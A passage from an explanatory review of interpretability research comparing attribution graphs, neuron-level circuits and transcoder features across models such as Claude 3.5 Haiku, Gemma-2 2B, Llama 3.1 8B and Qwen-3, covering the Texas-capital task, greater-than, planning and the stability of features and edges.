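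The result also holds in a much smaller model. The paper on *circuit-tracer* reports a CLT graph for Gemma-2 2B with a Texas step. Multiplying the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to ten times their original values, in layers 16 to 21, lowered the probability of "Austin" from 0.441 to 0.087 and made "Sacramento" the top answer at 0.303. Edits this large could push the model into states it never reaches on normal text. The remaining 0.087 could come from the shortcut or from Texas information that the edits missed.

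### The same task traced through neurons

Both graphs use CLTs, so they could share errors typical of CLTs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced a version of the task in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without any learned dictionary.

Arora and colleagues argue that neurons looked like poor units for circuits in earlier comparisons partly because those studies treated each coordinate of an MLP layer's output as a neuron. The layer has already mixed its neurons together by that point. Using the activations before the mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller.

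The rest of the improvement came from RelP (relevance patching), a better way of scoring neurons. Like an attribution graph, RelP holds attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run. It also needs a rule for gated MLP layers, where a neuron's activation is s × g × u. Here g and u are the neuron's two dot products with the input, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on g. RelP holds s fixed too, but g and u both still depend on the input, so ordinary gradients count their product twice.

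For example, if s = 0.5, g = 2 and u = 3, the activation is their product, 3. Multiplying inputs by gradients assigns 3 to the route through g and 3 to the route through u, for a total of 6. RelP halves the gradient at each such product, so each route gets 1.5 and the total matches the activation. A neuron's score is its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. When the researchers have a matched pair of prompts, they replace the activation with the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts. One backward pass scores every neuron, while the usual alternative, integrated gradients, took ten passes in this study.

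Arora and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars". They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result on two tests. When they set every other neuron to its average value, the model still preferred the right verb about as strongly as before. When they set only the chosen neurons to their averages, the preference almost disappeared, which suggests that no large backup route was available. Circuits made of SAE features had to be about the same size.

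The 200 neurons carry only the difference between singular and plural. The test sentences follow fixed templates, so the average values of the other neurons still carry whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb should come next.

The circuits were much less sparse in edges than in neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to keep a little over 80% of the behaviour. A diagram with a few dozen arrows between these neurons would therefore leave out most of the connections the behaviour depends on, even if it had the right nodes.

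For the capital task, they wrote 50 questions in the style of the Dallas prompt. Tracing the Dallas question gave 257 neurons, each with a machine-written description. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups: "Dallas", "state", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer. The "Texas" group has only two neurons, and suppressing it made the model name the capitals of other states.

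They also steered one neuron from the "say a capital" group on all 50 questions, scaling its activation by factors from 0 to 2. On most questions this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is the better evidence of the two, because the factors stay close to normal activity and the result doesn't depend on a single question.

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma-2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
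|---|---|---|---|
| Units | CLT, 30 million features | CLT, 2.5 million features | Neurons |
| Edit to the state step | Texas replaced by California | Texas replaced by California | Two Texas neurons suppressed |
| New top answer | Sacramento | Sacramento | Capital of another state |

This finding parallels the earlier one but doesn't strictly replicate it, because both the models and the units differ. If the neuron graph had lacked a Texas step, we could not have told whether the CLT graph was wrong or Llama worked differently. The agreement on six groups is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Arora and colleagues knew the groups from the earlier study and chose 23 neurons out of 257. The steering results are stronger evidence, since knowing what to look for doesn't make two neurons control which state's capital the model names.

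A strict test would trace one model on one prompt with several methods, at least one of which doesn't hold attention patterns fixed. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes such a method and applies it to the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B. The edges in its traces are the signals that cause heads to attend where they do. Researchers could compare the Dallas trace with the CLT graph of the same model.

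### A task with a known mechanism

Comparing a graph with an independently discovered mechanism is a harder test than comparing two new graphs. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* makes this comparison for the "greater-than" task in GPT-2 Small. Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had partly worked out the mechanism in 2023. They found MLP neurons that together suppress years before the start date and promote years after it.

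Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a CLT with about 590,000 features and built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt. The overall route matched the earlier account. Influence ran from the "11" token to the final position, mostly through late layers, and the most influential features promoted larger numbers.

The individual features matched less well. For each one, Goodfire varied the start year and measured how strongly the feature promoted or suppressed each possible end year.

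| End years the feature promotes | Start years for which it does so |
|---|---|
| Above about 12, and most strongly above 60 | Nearly all, with little difference between them |
| From about 10 to 30 | 6 to 14 |
| Around 11 | 11 only |
| Low years, while suppressing high ones | Below 27 |
| Even years | Odd years |

The effect of the neurons from 2023 depended on the start year. The effect of the first feature in the table hardly does, so it would promote 62 even for a war that started in 1790. The second and third features look like entries in a lookup table, and the fourth does the opposite of "greater than".

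These features may still reflect something real, because the task as researchers define it is only part of what the model has to predict. A war that starts in 1711 is more likely to end in 1714 than in 1790, so a feature that favours low years can help the model predict a plausible length.

Two of Goodfire's choices also weaken the comparison. It chose features from a single prompt, whereas the 2023 study combined many, and features selected for 1711 will naturally include some that work only near 11. Goodfire also measured only each feature's direct effect on the output, not its effects through other features. For several features, the texts that activate them most suggest a different role from the measured one.

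In an August 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, including researchers from Goodfire, suggest that the narrow features likely result from training for sparsity. They describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" of single prompts, and propose combining graphs from many prompts to recover the general rule. Combining graphs would help if the narrow features together cover the whole range, but it would not show whether GPT-2 uses one rule or many special cases, since a complete lookup table and a general rule give the same answers.

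### Planning as a claim that can fail

Many conclusions from graphs are too vague for a second method to contradict. Hanna and Ameisen avoided this in their study of planning by first stating what would count as a plan. Earlier studies had often accepted that a model plans if a probe can read a future word from its activations. But a probe could also predict the future output of a model that always writes the same token. Hanna and Ameisen require an internal representation that meets two conditions:

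- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write a particular word or concept more than one token later.
- Backward planning: it also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word or concept.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin at the word "Texas" might meet the first condition. It probably wouldn't meet the second, because "is" comes next whatever the capital.

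Both conditions are about the original model's output after an intervention, so neither depends on a particular dictionary. Someone working with neurons or probes could test the same claim and might find it false.

Hanna and Ameisen used PLTs on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. One task used prompts like the earlier one about financial records, which needs "an" before "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest models always chose "a", and the other two scored in between.

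In the graphs, features for "accountant" fed into features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the right article less likely in cases that needed "an", and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases the model had got wrong. Neither edit had much effect where the right article was "a", presumably because the model writes "a" by default. Boosting random features did not help.

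Overlap between the "accountant" direction and the output direction for "an" can't alone explain the result. If it could, no intermediate step would be involved, and the edits would work about as well with all other features held fixed. When the researchers repeated the edits this way, the effects were much smaller, and boosting the planning features did harm as often as good.

Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. They argue against this with a second task, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are" before stating how many dogs are left. "Is 1" is much less plausible as a single unit.

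In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for a planned rhyming word such as "rabbit" are active at the line break before the model writes the line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and added one for "green", the final word changed only if they made the edit at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar plans in Qwen-3 by weakening the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line and strengthening those for a different rhyme. The largest model normally rhymes correctly about 60% of the time. After the edit, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence that they plan ahead.

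If the model planned backward from the rhyme, steering it towards a new rhyme should also have made the rest of the second line a better lead-in to that rhyme. The researchers removed the last word from both the steered and original lines and asked the model, still steered towards the new rhyme, to fill it in. The steered lines differed from the originals, but the model produced the new rhyme about equally often after both, so the steered lines were no better as lead-ins.

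This negative result is tentative because the rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, so the steering may have changed only part of a plan. The difference from Claude 3.5 Haiku could also come from the dictionaries, since one study used PLTs and the other a CLT. Model size is another likely factor, because results for the larger Qwen models tended to go in the expected direction, and some of their graphs contained features for planning a short phrase such as "in the night". Across the tasks, forward planning appeared in smaller models than backward planning did.

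### Concepts, features and edges

Claims that an intermediate concept is present have been the most stable. The Texas step appeared in three models and in two kinds of unit, and changing it changed the answer as expected each time. But researchers chose this task because it had already worked. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so we can't infer from agreement on the clearest case how often methods would agree on an average prompt.

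Comparisons within one model give more mixed results. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) traced Gemma 2 2B on a question about the winner of a basketball league, once with PLTs and once with SAEs. The features for time in later layers overlapped strongly, but the SAE circuit had no nodes in layers 4 to 7, where the PLTs had found features for particular years and for time in general. The two circuits therefore differ in where time first appears, though this is a preliminary comparison on one question. On the MIT licence text, the CLT and PLT graphs differed in whether they included an intermediate grammatical step.

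Rewording a prompt is an easier test than changing the feature set. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) built graphs for five wordings of each question and found that the features the graphs shared behaved consistently. But all five graphs use the same dictionary, so any errors in it would affect all of them.

Exact features are less stable than concepts, but their descriptions give some idea of which ones will reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues compared machine-written explanations of SAE features that reappear in nearly every training run with explanations of those that almost never do. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4% of the explanations for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. A node for Texas is therefore more likely to reappear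 than a node for words containing "ab".

Individual edges depend most on the training run. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) trained SAEs on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M from six random starting points, then tried to reconstruct each run's graph from another's. A reconstruction that reproduces every edge weight exactly scores 1, and an empty graph scores 0. Matching each feature to at most one feature in the other run scored 0.22. Allowing each feature to be a weighted sum of several features from the other run raised the score to 0.57.

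For example, suppose a feature in run A has the direction 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are features in run B. Per unit of activation, b₁ has an edge of 1 to some target and b₂ has an edge of −0.5. The feature in run A then has an edge of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.2 to the same target. The two runs contain the same information, although the edge in run A equals neither edge in run B.

The sum is wrong if one of its parts is missing. Li's SAEs keep only the 32 highest-scoring features at each position. If run B keeps b₁ but b₂ ranks just below the cutoff, the reconstructed edge is 0.6, three times too large. For edges between features active in the first run, the score was 0.85 with all of the second run's features and 0.47 with only its active ones. Restoring the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%.

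These results come from SAEs on one small model, and transcoders may behave differently. But they suggest that two graphs with few matching edges can still describe much the same connections. They also give another reason to treat a missing edge as weak evidence that a connection is absent, because the feature it would have come from may have fallen just below the cutoff in that run.
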